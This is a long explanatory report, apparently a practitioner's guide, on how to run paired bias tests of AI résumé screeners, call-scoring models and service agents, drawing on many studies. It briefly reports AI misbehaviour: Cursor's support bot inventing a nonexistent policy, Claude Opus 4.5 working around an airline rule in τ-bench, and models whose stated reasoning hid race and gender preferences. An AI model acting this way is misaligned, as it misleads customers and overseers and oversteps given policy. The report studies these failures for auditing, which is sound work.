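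Suppose a model judges 100 calls, each in three versions that describe the employee as a trainee, a regular employee or a senior adviser. Comparing each call's versions in pairs gives 300 comparisons. For 90 calls, the model gives the same answer to all three versions. For the other ten, it answers "yes" for the senior adviser and "no" for the other two, so two of the three pairs differ. The flip rate, or share of pairs with different answers, is 20/300, or 6.7%, although the job title affected the result for 10% of the calls.

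As in the résumé tests, the flip rate doesn't reveal whether one group loses more often, so an employer needs to check that separately.

Averaged over all the traits, the models' flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Larger models generally did better. The next table gives averages across the 18 models for most of the traits.

| What changed | Flip rate |
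|---|---|
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% |
| Religion, name only | 6.3% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Past review scores | 9.0% |
| Religion, name and phrases | 9.2% |
| Type of customer | 9.6% |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

Earlier coaching notes had by far the largest effect. Placing a comment such as "needs more empathy" before the call in the model's input often changed how the model rated that call. The score for improvement differed by an average of 25.6 points between versions with different notes, compared with 3.5 points when the employee's gender changed. An unfair review could therefore lower the score in the next one, and the employee's record would then appear to show a persistent weakness. Employers can easily avoid this, at least when scoring individual calls, by leaving the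 history out.

Ethnicity and religion had more effect when the employee's speech reflected them. Some of this may come from how the researchers wrote the phrases. In one published example, a version meant to suggest a white employee replaced "how" with "howdy folks, how's it going?" A reviewer asked about tone might reasonably judge that greeting differently, regardless of who used it. The researchers had a model check that each edit preserved the meaning of the call, and human reviewers confirmed this for about 98% of the edits with such phrases. But an edit can preserve the meaning and still change how professional the employee sounds.

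### Flips without a change of trait

A model may give different answers to the same input, as the résumé tests showed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured this by rerunning the original transcripts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 1.3% of its answers when nothing in the transcript changed and 5.4% when a trait changed. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its apparent bias could be ordinary variation between runs.

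Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed an answer on a rerun but had a flip rate of 10.6%. The researchers interpret results like this as consistent bias, but the test isn't enough to establish that. They set most of the models to give their most likely answer each time, which removes nearly all the randomness from a rerun. A borderline answer might still flip after any small edit, including one that reveals nothing about the employee. A better comparison would replace a man's name with another man's name from the same ethnic group. If that changed 5% of answers and a switch to a woman's name changed 7%, only the difference of two percentage points would suggest gender bias.

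Employees can also lose out simply because the model is wrong. The researchers had three trained people label each answer and treated the majority label as correct. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and a version of GPT-5 mini, agreed with these labels 79% to 83% of the time, so they were wrong on about one question in five. Their flip rates ranged from 6.3% to 10.9%, and the more accurate models were not reliably more consistent.

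Instructions to judge fairly had a limited effect. When the researchers added them for eight models, changes in flip rate ranged from a rise of 0.3 percentage points to a fall of 4.2. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell by 2.5 points, nearly half of its original 5.4%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose slightly. An employer would have to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

All of these tests began with a written transcript, so they miss any bias that arises when software converts speech to text. Observe.AI's own transcription software had a word error rate of 11.2%. If the software makes more errors with some accents, employees with those accents may get worse ratings for things they never said. The tests also used only models from 2025 or earlier. Observe.AI has a commercial interest in the subject, although these results don't make automated scoring look good.

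### Answers about pay, leave and benefits

There is much less public evidence on agents that answer employees' own questions. The closest well-known case is a New York City chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their employees' tips. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) cites this example, along with chatbots that got simple questions about tax filing wrong. An employer that followed the city chatbot's advice would have underpaid its staff, who might never have learned why.

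Pay and leave questions are difficult because the answer usually depends on both a general rule and one person's records. Mortgage lending poses a similar problem, which *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures with 188 test cases built from 47 questions that loan staff had put to a working AI assistant. In each case, a model received an artificial bank statement, often with the customer's loan application, and had to answer yes or no, or list the relevant payments or accounts. The mortgage company Tidalwave partly funded the research and employs some of the researchers.

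Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall F1 score, at 80.8%. F1 gives partial credit for incomplete lists and penalises both missing and wrongly included items. Gemini scored 97% on yes-or-no questions but only 72% when it had to list payments. Nearly all its mistakes on those lists were wrong inclusions, such as counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase.

When the researchers gave the models access to the lending guide of Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They think this is because the guide mostly covers procedure and doesn't settle awkward cases, such as whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent. Company handbooks may well have the same gap. An HR agent could quote the parental-leave policy correctly and still misjudge whether someone who changed from contractor to employee in March qualifies for leave.

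### Customers who write in dialect

Customers do not usually state their race or origin when they ask for help, but the way they write can suggest it. A service agent may also understand some dialects less well than others. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, for this by checking whether equivalent questions got equally good answers.

The researchers started with questions that Amazon had suggested for Rufus or had published as examples of what shoppers asked. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules from a database that linguists compiled, and adds each feature with a probability that depends on how common it is in the dialect. The researchers preferred it to a language model because language models tend to exaggerate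 dialects.

Next they made the questions less formal in three steps. They put everything in lower case, then removed the punctuation, and finally added typing errors such as missing or swapped letters. Together with the standard American versions, this made 720 prompts. They typed each one into the app by hand and cleared the chat history afterward.

A response counted as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or replied that it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it contained a factual error. If the question was about a product, a correct response had to point to relevant text on that product's page. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. It was also unsure significantly more often with Indian and Singaporean English.

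Typing errors made the problem worse. Rufus could often interpret misspelled questions in standard English but was less able to in the other dialects. With typing errors added, the difference in incorrect answers was statistically significant only for Singaporean English.

Much of the problem came from questions that left out a form of the verb "to be", which is a regular feature of African American and Singaporean English. When a product question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When an otherwise identical question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69%). Instead of answering, it searched for other jackets.

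This may happen because Rufus processes the shorter question as a list of search terms. If so, anyone who leaves out the verb while typing in a hurry would have the same problem, but people whose dialect regularly drops it would have the problem far more often. Amazon could probably fix this fault with suitable training examples. An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed it unless the test included such questions.

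The audit measures how Rufus treats certain kinds of text, which may differ from what real speakers write to it. The program added nothing to some of the Chicano English questions, so they were identical to the standard ones. It changed some Appalachian versions so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. Harvey and colleagues say collecting questions from speakers of each dialect would be better, but outside auditors often can't afford to. The test also dates from 2025 or earlier, and Rufus may have improved since.

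### Judgments about dialect speakers

A model can also be biased against people who use a dialect it understands well. In earlier work that Harvey and colleagues describe, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard English, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models linked the African American English versions with less prestigious jobs and more negative adjectives.

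Harvey and colleagues dispute whether those pairs isolate dialect. The people who translated the tweets into standard English also made them more formal and often removed swear words, although they were told to keep them. In more than 10% of pairs, the African American version had more swearing. A model might therefore have been reacting partly to tone. This objection weakens the evidence from that dataset but doesn't explain similar findings from other texts.

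In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, and paired them with standard German translations checked by a native speaker. They presented the two versions as the work of different writers and asked models to decide, for instance, which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. All ten models tended to make the stereotypical choice. They also linked dialect writers with negative adjectives, including unfriendliness, although the one favourable stereotype in the test was that dialect speakers are friendly.

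The models showed more bias when the prompt stated that someone wrote in dialect than when it only showed the text. If a service agent keeps notes on customers, a note that someone "speaks Bavarian dialect", perhaps added to help the next employee, could do more harm than the customer's own words. But the models had to choose between fixed options with little other information, so the results probably exaggerate how often dialect would affect a decision about someone with a full record.

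The effect of naming a group also depends on the task. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two small open models refused more requests when a user said he was Black. When requests were in dialect, the models refused fewer but produced more negative content.

### Names in a customer's records

Most tests for name bias change the name of the person under review, but Toles and colleagues changed the name of someone who had paid money into a mortgage applicant's account. They added a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT" (a transfer through the main US network for bank payments), followed by the sender's name, which was the only thing that could suggest the deposit came from abroad. Then they asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin".

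Across seven models, a deposit counted as possibly foreign 15.7% of the time when the sender had an English name and 74.0% of the time when the name came from one of five other languages. The table divides the non-English names into three groups, and the middle group contains Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names spelled in Latin letters.

| Model | English | Spanish or French | Arabic, Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters | Arabic, Hindi or Chinese in original script |
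|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 57% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 23% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 57% | 100% |

The last column contributes most to the headline figure, but US bank statements seldom show names in Arabic or Chinese script. With names in Latin letters, the models flagged about half of the deposits, still roughly three times the rate for English names. The results differ greatly by model. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the personal names in Latin letters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged nearly all of the non-English ones and 40% of the English ones. There were only ten names per language, so small differences between models mean little.

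The question left room for speculation, since almost any deposit "could" be foreign. A loan officer who received the list might still ask the applicant to document every payment on it. Applicants whose relatives or employers have non-English names would then face more paperwork and delay, whatever their own names. A fairness audit that compared applicants only by their own race or name could miss part of this effect.

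The researchers reduced the bias by making the models more cautious. They told each model to list every payment that might be relevant, state its assumptions, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then kept only the payments rated 5. The gap between English and non-English names fell from 58 to 33 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.5 it disappeared. In the main benchmark, this method improved the overall scores of six of the seven models, but several of them missed relevant payments more often. Staff looking for fraud or undeclared debts may find that trade-off unacceptable.

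### Wrong answers to customers

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow refunds after travel.

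Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more accurate than another, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Without his screenshot of the conversation, Moffatt would have found it much harder to prove what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is poor evidence about language models in particular. The mistake was easy to detect in principle, because someone could have compared the chatbot's answer with the correct rule already on the company's website.

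A more recent case was harder to check this way. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched computers. Some emailed support and received a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Users complained online and some cancelled their subscriptions before one of the company's founders explained the mistake and apologised. The company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts, and it began to label AI replies to support emails.

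In this case, the invented answer also hid a technical fault. A support employee who didn't know the cause might have reported the problem to the engineers, but the confident explanation gave nobody a reason to investigate. The company found out because many customers received the same kind of answer and could compare them in public. Someone who asks about a personal bill can't compare the answer with other customers' answers, which is one reason for companies to monitor live conversations.

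### Success over repeated tasks

Service agents handle the same kinds of request repeatedly, so a company needs to know how likely they are to succeed every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The same calculation applies to a single case with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error in 82% of cases.

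Real attempts are often not independent, so agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of attempts across ten kinds of request. The first has a 90% chance of success on every kind, while the second always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. If each agent tries every kind eight times, the first will succeed all eight times on about 43% of the kinds, and the second on 90%.

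The second agent may be less fair than the first, even though it looks more reliable. A customer whom the first agent fails will probably succeed on another try, but the second agent will fail a customer with the tenth kind of request every time. If one group makes that request more than others, the group as a whole gets worse service. Rufus behaved more like the second agent. It consistently gave the same response to the same question, so a customer would have gained nothing by repeating "This jacket machine washable?"

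Toles and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mortgage questions. They gave the models two versions of each case, with the same question and type of answer but different documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 23% of all cases wrong, with no partial credit. It got the second version wrong 76% of the time after a mistake on the first, compared with 7% after a correct answer. It therefore failed both versions about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% if its errors had been independent. The other models were between 3 and 7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if they had got the first wrong.

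A company that finds one wrong answer should immediately test similar cases, because the agent has probably made the same mistake with other customers. Running the agent several times and taking the most common answer helps with random errors but will do little about mistakes it makes consistently.

The benchmark τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests repeated success directly. One language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent under test talks to this customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up or change orders and bookings. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state, so a polite conversation with the wrong refund counts as a failure. The benchmark's reliability measure, written pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks:

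pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

Here p is the agent's chance of success on one attempt at a given task. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than 25% of them.

Agents have improved greatly since then. A successor benchmark, τ²-bench, added telephone-company tasks in which the customer also has to act, such as by changing a setting on a phone. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 96.7% of these in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 99.3% in February 2026. Claude completed 91.9% of the shop tasks. The companies reported these results for their own models, and the figures are averages for single attempts. If Claude had the same 91.9% chance of completing every shop task, it would complete a given task eight times in a row about half the time. That rate could be much higher if its failures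 were concentrated in a few tasks.

Some of the remaining failures may come from faults in the test. In one airline task, the policy did not allow changes to a basic economy ticket, so the agent was expected to refuse. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 instead found a way to make the change within the written rules, by upgrading the ticket first. The benchmark counted this as an error, although the solution would have pleased the customer. The airline might have liked it less.

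The published averages also don't separate results by customers' dialect or name. An agent could score 99% with simulated customers who write standard English and still fail most customers whose dialect omits the word "is".

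## Paired tests before deployment

An employer can learn much about how its own agent will treat different groups of applicants or customers by running paired tests before deployment. A developer's average scores don't show this. The method is simple, but a careless test can easily miss a real bias or show one that doesn't exist.

### The procedure

A sound paired test has eight steps:

1. Decide in advance which traits to test, what result counts as a failure and how many pairs the test needs.
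2. Collect real inputs, such as the employer's own job postings with résumés like those it receives, or transcripts of real service calls.
3. Make versions of each input that differ in one trait, and check that nothing else has changed.
4. Run every version through the complete system, with the instructions, company information, tools and cut-off score that it will have in use.
5. If the system compares candidates with one another, run each comparison in both orders.
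6. Run some identical inputs several times to learn how often the answers change by chance.
7. Count the pairs in which the two versions got different results, note which version did better, and calculate the gap and its margin of error.
8. If the test covers several traits or models, demand stronger evidence for each finding.

The pass mark needs to be set before the test because an employer that has seen the results can usually find a measure on which they look acceptable. The four-fifths rule is a poor pass mark here because it would pass a screener that advanced 50% of the white candidates and 41% of the Black candidates, even though the candidates in each pair had identical qualifications.

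Testing the complete system takes more work than testing its model. If an agent looks up applicants in a database, the tester has to change the name there too, or the agent may conclude that the record and the résumé belong to different people. The inputs need to include borderline cases, because when a system accepts or rejects nearly everyone, a preference can change few of its decisions. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave their invented candidates small weaknesses for this reason.

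Testing each pair in both orders prevents a preference for a position from looking like a preference for a group. Suppose a model picks the second candidate 60% of the time, regardless of gender. If the tester always puts the woman's résumé second, the model will seem to favour women by 20 percentage points. Tan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the two scores.

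### Counting the pairs that differ

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. One of them, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, each with one white-sounding name and one Black-sounding name. It advanced only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs.

Let N be the number of pairs, a the number in which both candidates advanced, b the number in which only the white name did, and c the number in which only the Black name did. Then:

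selection rate for white names = (a + b)/N

selection rate for Black names = (a + c)/N

gap = (b − c)/N = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

A pair in which both candidates advance adds one to each group's total, so the number of such pairs, a, cancels out of the difference between the totals. A pair in which neither advances adds nothing to either total. These pairs therefore don't show which group the model favours, but they do affect the overall selection rate and therefore the impact ratio.

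If the model had no preference between the groups, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. About 698 would favour the white name, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual figure was 255 higher, or more than 13 standard deviations. McNemar's test expresses the same comparison as a single number:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

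Subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers. If there were no real preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain a value of 186. The statistic doesn't measure how large the bias is, though. A gap one-tenth the size would produce about the same value in a test with 100 times as many pairs.

A 5% risk of a false alarm per test adds up over many tests. If all 14 models were unbiased, there would be a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one crossing the 3.84 threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold to about 8.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast seemed to favour Black names at the ordinary threshold but did not reach the stricter one.

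Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant gap also produces false alarms. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoided this by testing in stages, with a threshold that started very strict and relaxed as data accumulated. They also dropped any test with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The two rules cut model calls by about a third.

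### How many pairs are enough

Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings. Something in a posting may bring out a preference in all four of its pairs, so they may provide less evidence than four pairs from different postings. To account for this, the researchers drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, kept each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

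Treating all the pairs as independent gives almost exactly the same range, so clustering hardly mattered here. It matters more when a test gets many answers from a few cases. Bone and colleagues collected 121,600 decisions from each version of a model, but these came from only 760 combinations of a vacancy and two candidates, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by combination. For the same reason, a test that runs 50 résumés 100 times each is still a small test.

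A small test will usually miss a gap of two points. If a system behaved like GPT-3.5-turbo, about 17 of 300 pairs would get different answers, perhaps 12 in favour of the white name and five in favour of the Black name. McNemar's statistic would be 6²/17, or 2.1, below the 3.84 threshold. A test of this size would detect the bias only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 1,000 pairs. Testing a less consistent system takes more pairs, because random differences hide the bias. If 15% of pairs got different answers, as with Llama 3.1 8B, detecting a two-point gap would take about 3,000 pairs.

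"No significant difference" is therefore a bad pass mark, because the easiest way to meet it is to run a small test. An employer could instead require the whole 95% range to lie within, say, one point of zero. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, a system as consistent as GPT-3.5-turbo would need more than 2,200 pairs to pass. Testing human recruiters on that many pairs would be a huge undertaking, but a language model can judge them quickly.

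### Chance variation

Random answers inflate the flip rate even when a trait has no effect. If a system advances an applicant with probability p on each run, the chance that two runs on the same résumé will disagree is:

2p(1 − p)

If an agent passes an applicant 95% of the time, two independent runs on the same application will give different results 9.5% of the time. For a borderline applicant who passes half the time, the results will differ 50% of the time. If 10% of decisions change when a man's name is swapped for a woman's, the changes might therefore be entirely due to chance. The tester needs to compare that rate with the rate for identical inputs.

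Random flips go in both directions equally often on average, so they don't create a gap between groups. But they widen the margin of error of the measured gap, and they matter to the applicants who are rejected by chance.

Repeating identical inputs reveals little when the system always gives its most likely answer, as in the test by Gao and colleagues. A better baseline is how often answers change when testers swap one name for another from the same group. The same is true for the ratings of contact-centre staff.

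### What a name conveys

Most paired tests use names to suggest race and gender, but a name can also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship, and often their age, because first names go in and out of fashion. If the Black names in a test are more common in poorer families than the white names are, the gap in results between them may partly reflect social class. Using many names makes the result less dependent on any single name but doesn't remove a class difference between the two sets.

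Pronouns, dialect or a direct statement can also indicate someone's group, and tests that use different cues don't always reach the same conclusion about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice. They indicated the user's race in four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". They used all of these except dialect to indicate gender as well.

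The cue used to suggest race affected the answers more than race itself did. The researchers measured how much each cue shifted the answers to each question. These shifts had a correlation of 0.98 when the cue was the same but the group differed, and only 0.66 when the group was the same but the cue differed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clear racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true of gender. A test with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

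One reason is that a model may infer very little from a first name. When asked the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of the requests with Black-associated names, depending on the list of names. The cues also changed other things. For example, earlier conversations made the text more complex, while the dialect versions were simpler to read.

These results are a good reason to use several cues and report the result for each separately, but they don't show that name tests of screeners are wrong a third of the time. The result that most cues give may itself be misleading, results from names seldom differed from it, and asking for advice is a different task from judging a résumé. A full name on a job application also gives a stronger signal. In most cases, the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested recognised the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

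In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. The names, titles and pronouns matched the gender, and the descriptions also differed, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the men's versions, by 1% to 2.8%, whether the instructions described the model as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior HR expert.

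The researchers then tested the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four of the models. The "male" descriptions raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. The men's names, titles and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter's role but only one in the expert's role. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap. An auditor who tested only the complete versions might have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's gender, when much of it came from the wording of the descriptions.

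That wording could still harm women if they or their referees use it more often in describing them. Hiding the name would not remove that effect, so a different remedy would be needed. Most of the models were also old or small, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

Testers also need to check how models perceive the comparison group. In a sample of the résumés, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but recognised the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly answering that they couldn't tell. The test therefore largely compared applicants whose ethnic background was obvious with applicants whose background wasn't.

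Varying candidates' names can't reveal every kind of discrimination, because hardly any name suggests a disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each of these traits directly in candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models that had undergone post-training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. An employer that tested only names would have missed the bias against disabled candidates. Most real applications don't state these traits so directly, so the test would be worth repeating with more natural signs, such as a request for an adjustment at the interview.

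### Realistic instructions

An AI screener can pass a bias test with simple instructions and fail once it has the information it would receive at work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on résumés from information technology workers, changing the names to suggest race and gender. They tested three leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and four open models. All received one of four instructions not to discriminate.

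With simple instructions, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When given Meta's details and asked for a yes-or-no answer, the three commercial models advanced Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps by gender were usually smaller and favoured women.

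The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under this rule, so the researchers used an older version. They also suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were causing the preference for Black candidates, but removing those statements made little difference.

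The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet advanced Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often and changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed. None of its reasoning about those résumés referred to race or gender. A recruiter reading only the explanations would have seen plausible remarks about experience and skills.

Arcuschin and colleagues later used the same collection of résumés to test seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4. They found unmentioned preferences for women in five models and for Black candidates in five, and none in the opposite direction. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, compared with up to 12 in the original study. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to their models always reasoning before answering. Their test also missed some real effects because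 it excluded preferences that the models mentioned and used strict thresholds.

This supports the direction of the earlier result but is not a fully independent replication, because it used the same résumés and a single software engineering job. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Including them might have given the models more to judge and reduced the effect of names. The models they tested are also well over a year old. An employer shouldn't assume that its own system has a ten-point gap, or that any gap favours Black applicants and women. It should repeat the test whenever the company information, the selection standard or the form of answer changes.

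### Auditing with real applications

Real application materials solve part of this problem. Gaebler and colleagues used a public-records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions, and transcribed the recordings. They gave each model an applicant's materials and a job description, and asked it to summarise the applicant's qualifications, rate their experience, professionalism and fit, and make an overall recommendation from 1 to 5.

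The researchers made eight versions of every application, combining two genders with four racial or ethnic groups. Applications contained clues to identity beyond the name at the top. Teachers quoted pupils who called them "Mr." or "Mrs.", and some described themselves as a mother or a husband. The researchers therefore changed names, titles and pronouns to match the intended group and replaced mentions of family or ethnic background with neutral placeholders. They also gave each version a college drawn at random from three large, diverse Texas universities, so that the college would not suggest a different race from the name.

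The researchers drew 20 full names for each group from the most distinctive names in a sample of North Carolina voter records, then asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. Without this check, a finding of no bias could mean only that the models hadn't noticed the trait. The researchers calculated margins of error by original application because the eight versions of one teacher's materials are not independent.

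The paired test showed a modest preference for women and minority applicants, which the selection rates had been too imprecise to establish. To check whether the preference depended on the wording of the instructions, the researchers had a model translate them into another language and back, which produced four new wordings. The preferences varied slightly but remained, even when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination.

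Real materials also have disadvantages. Removing contradictory details takes time and removes some of the realism that makes the materials valuable. Results from teachers in one district may not apply to warehouse workers or engineers. The models originally tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the method has more lasting value than the measured gaps. For most employers, the best starting point is their own past applications, if they have permission to use them.

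### Removing names from résumés

If names influence a screener, an employer can hide them. This removes the direct effect of the name, but the system can still react to other signs of the trait the name suggested.

Hiding names, titles, pronouns and colleges in the teaching applications changed the impact ratios relatively little, and Gaebler and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. Previous jobs can reveal an applicant's gender, and interview answers can reveal their dialect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Raghavan and colleagues' finding that hiring tools can have an adverse impact even without information about protected traits. Vendors' claims about reducing bias were often unsupported.

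Karvonen and Marks tested one such sign by adding a line about a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates with links to the Black colleges. To check whether race was the reason, the researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in separate texts, and neutralised it. This greatly reduced the effect of the college, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' reputations.

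Neutralising that pattern also reduced the bias from names, to at most about 2.5 points in every setting. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which employers using a commercial service usually don't have.

Hobbies and languages can also reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues wrote résumés without names for 100 real jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that were irrelevant to the job but associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. On a scale where 1 means perfect classification, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender. In simulated hiring decisions, the 18 models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese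 and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations did not reliably reduce the differences between groups and sometimes increased them.

The languages listed on a résumé were enough on their own to identify ethnicity. When the researchers removed them, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130. An employer could hide languages that a job doesn't require, but customer service jobs may require them. The results show that bias can survive anonymisation. However, the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so the results overstate how easily a model could infer ethnicity or gender from an ordinary résumé.

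### Traits nobody thought to test

A paired test usually covers only the traits the tester chose. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to widen the search by having a language model read 30 sample inputs and suggest details that might affect a decision. Other models then created versions of the inputs with more or less of each detail. A judge rejected 42% of the suggestions because the edits also changed something else. In the remaining tests, the model QwQ-32B advanced applicants 4 percentage points more often if they appeared to speak Spanish, although the job description didn't mention the language.

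To see how much this method might miss, the researchers gave a model 40 preferences in a loan task and told it not to reveal them. The method found 34. Employers could check an auditor's work the same way, by planting a known bias in a copy of their system and seeing whether the auditor finds it. The method can't find a preference based on a detail that the first model never suggests, and someone still has to decide whether each preference it finds is unfair.

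Passing a test is also weak evidence about situations the test doesn't cover. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks and found that internal signals influencing hiring could differ by demographic group even when the models' decisions did not directly show a difference. Changing the job or the cut-off might make such a difference appear in the decisions.

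### Qualifications that differ between groups

The most important limit of paired tests is that they can't detect bias that works through qualifications or experience that one group has more often than another, because they hold qualifications constant.

Suppose equally capable men and women apply for a job, but 25% of the women and 5% of the men have a two-year gap in employment. The screener rejects everyone with a gap and advances half of the others. It will advance 37.5% of the women and 47.5% of the men, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If a tester changes only the names, the screener's decisions will stay the same, so its flip rate will be zero and it will pass. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a screener that deletes names before making a decision will also pass a name test, whatever else it penalises.

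Employers can partly overcome this by testing the suspected detail directly. Here, the tester would submit each résumé with and without the employment gap and find that the gap lowers the chance of advancing by 50 percentage points. Because the gap is 20 percentage points more common among women, the expected difference in selection rates is 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. An employer that knows how common employment gaps are in each group can calculate this before the screener rejects any applicants.

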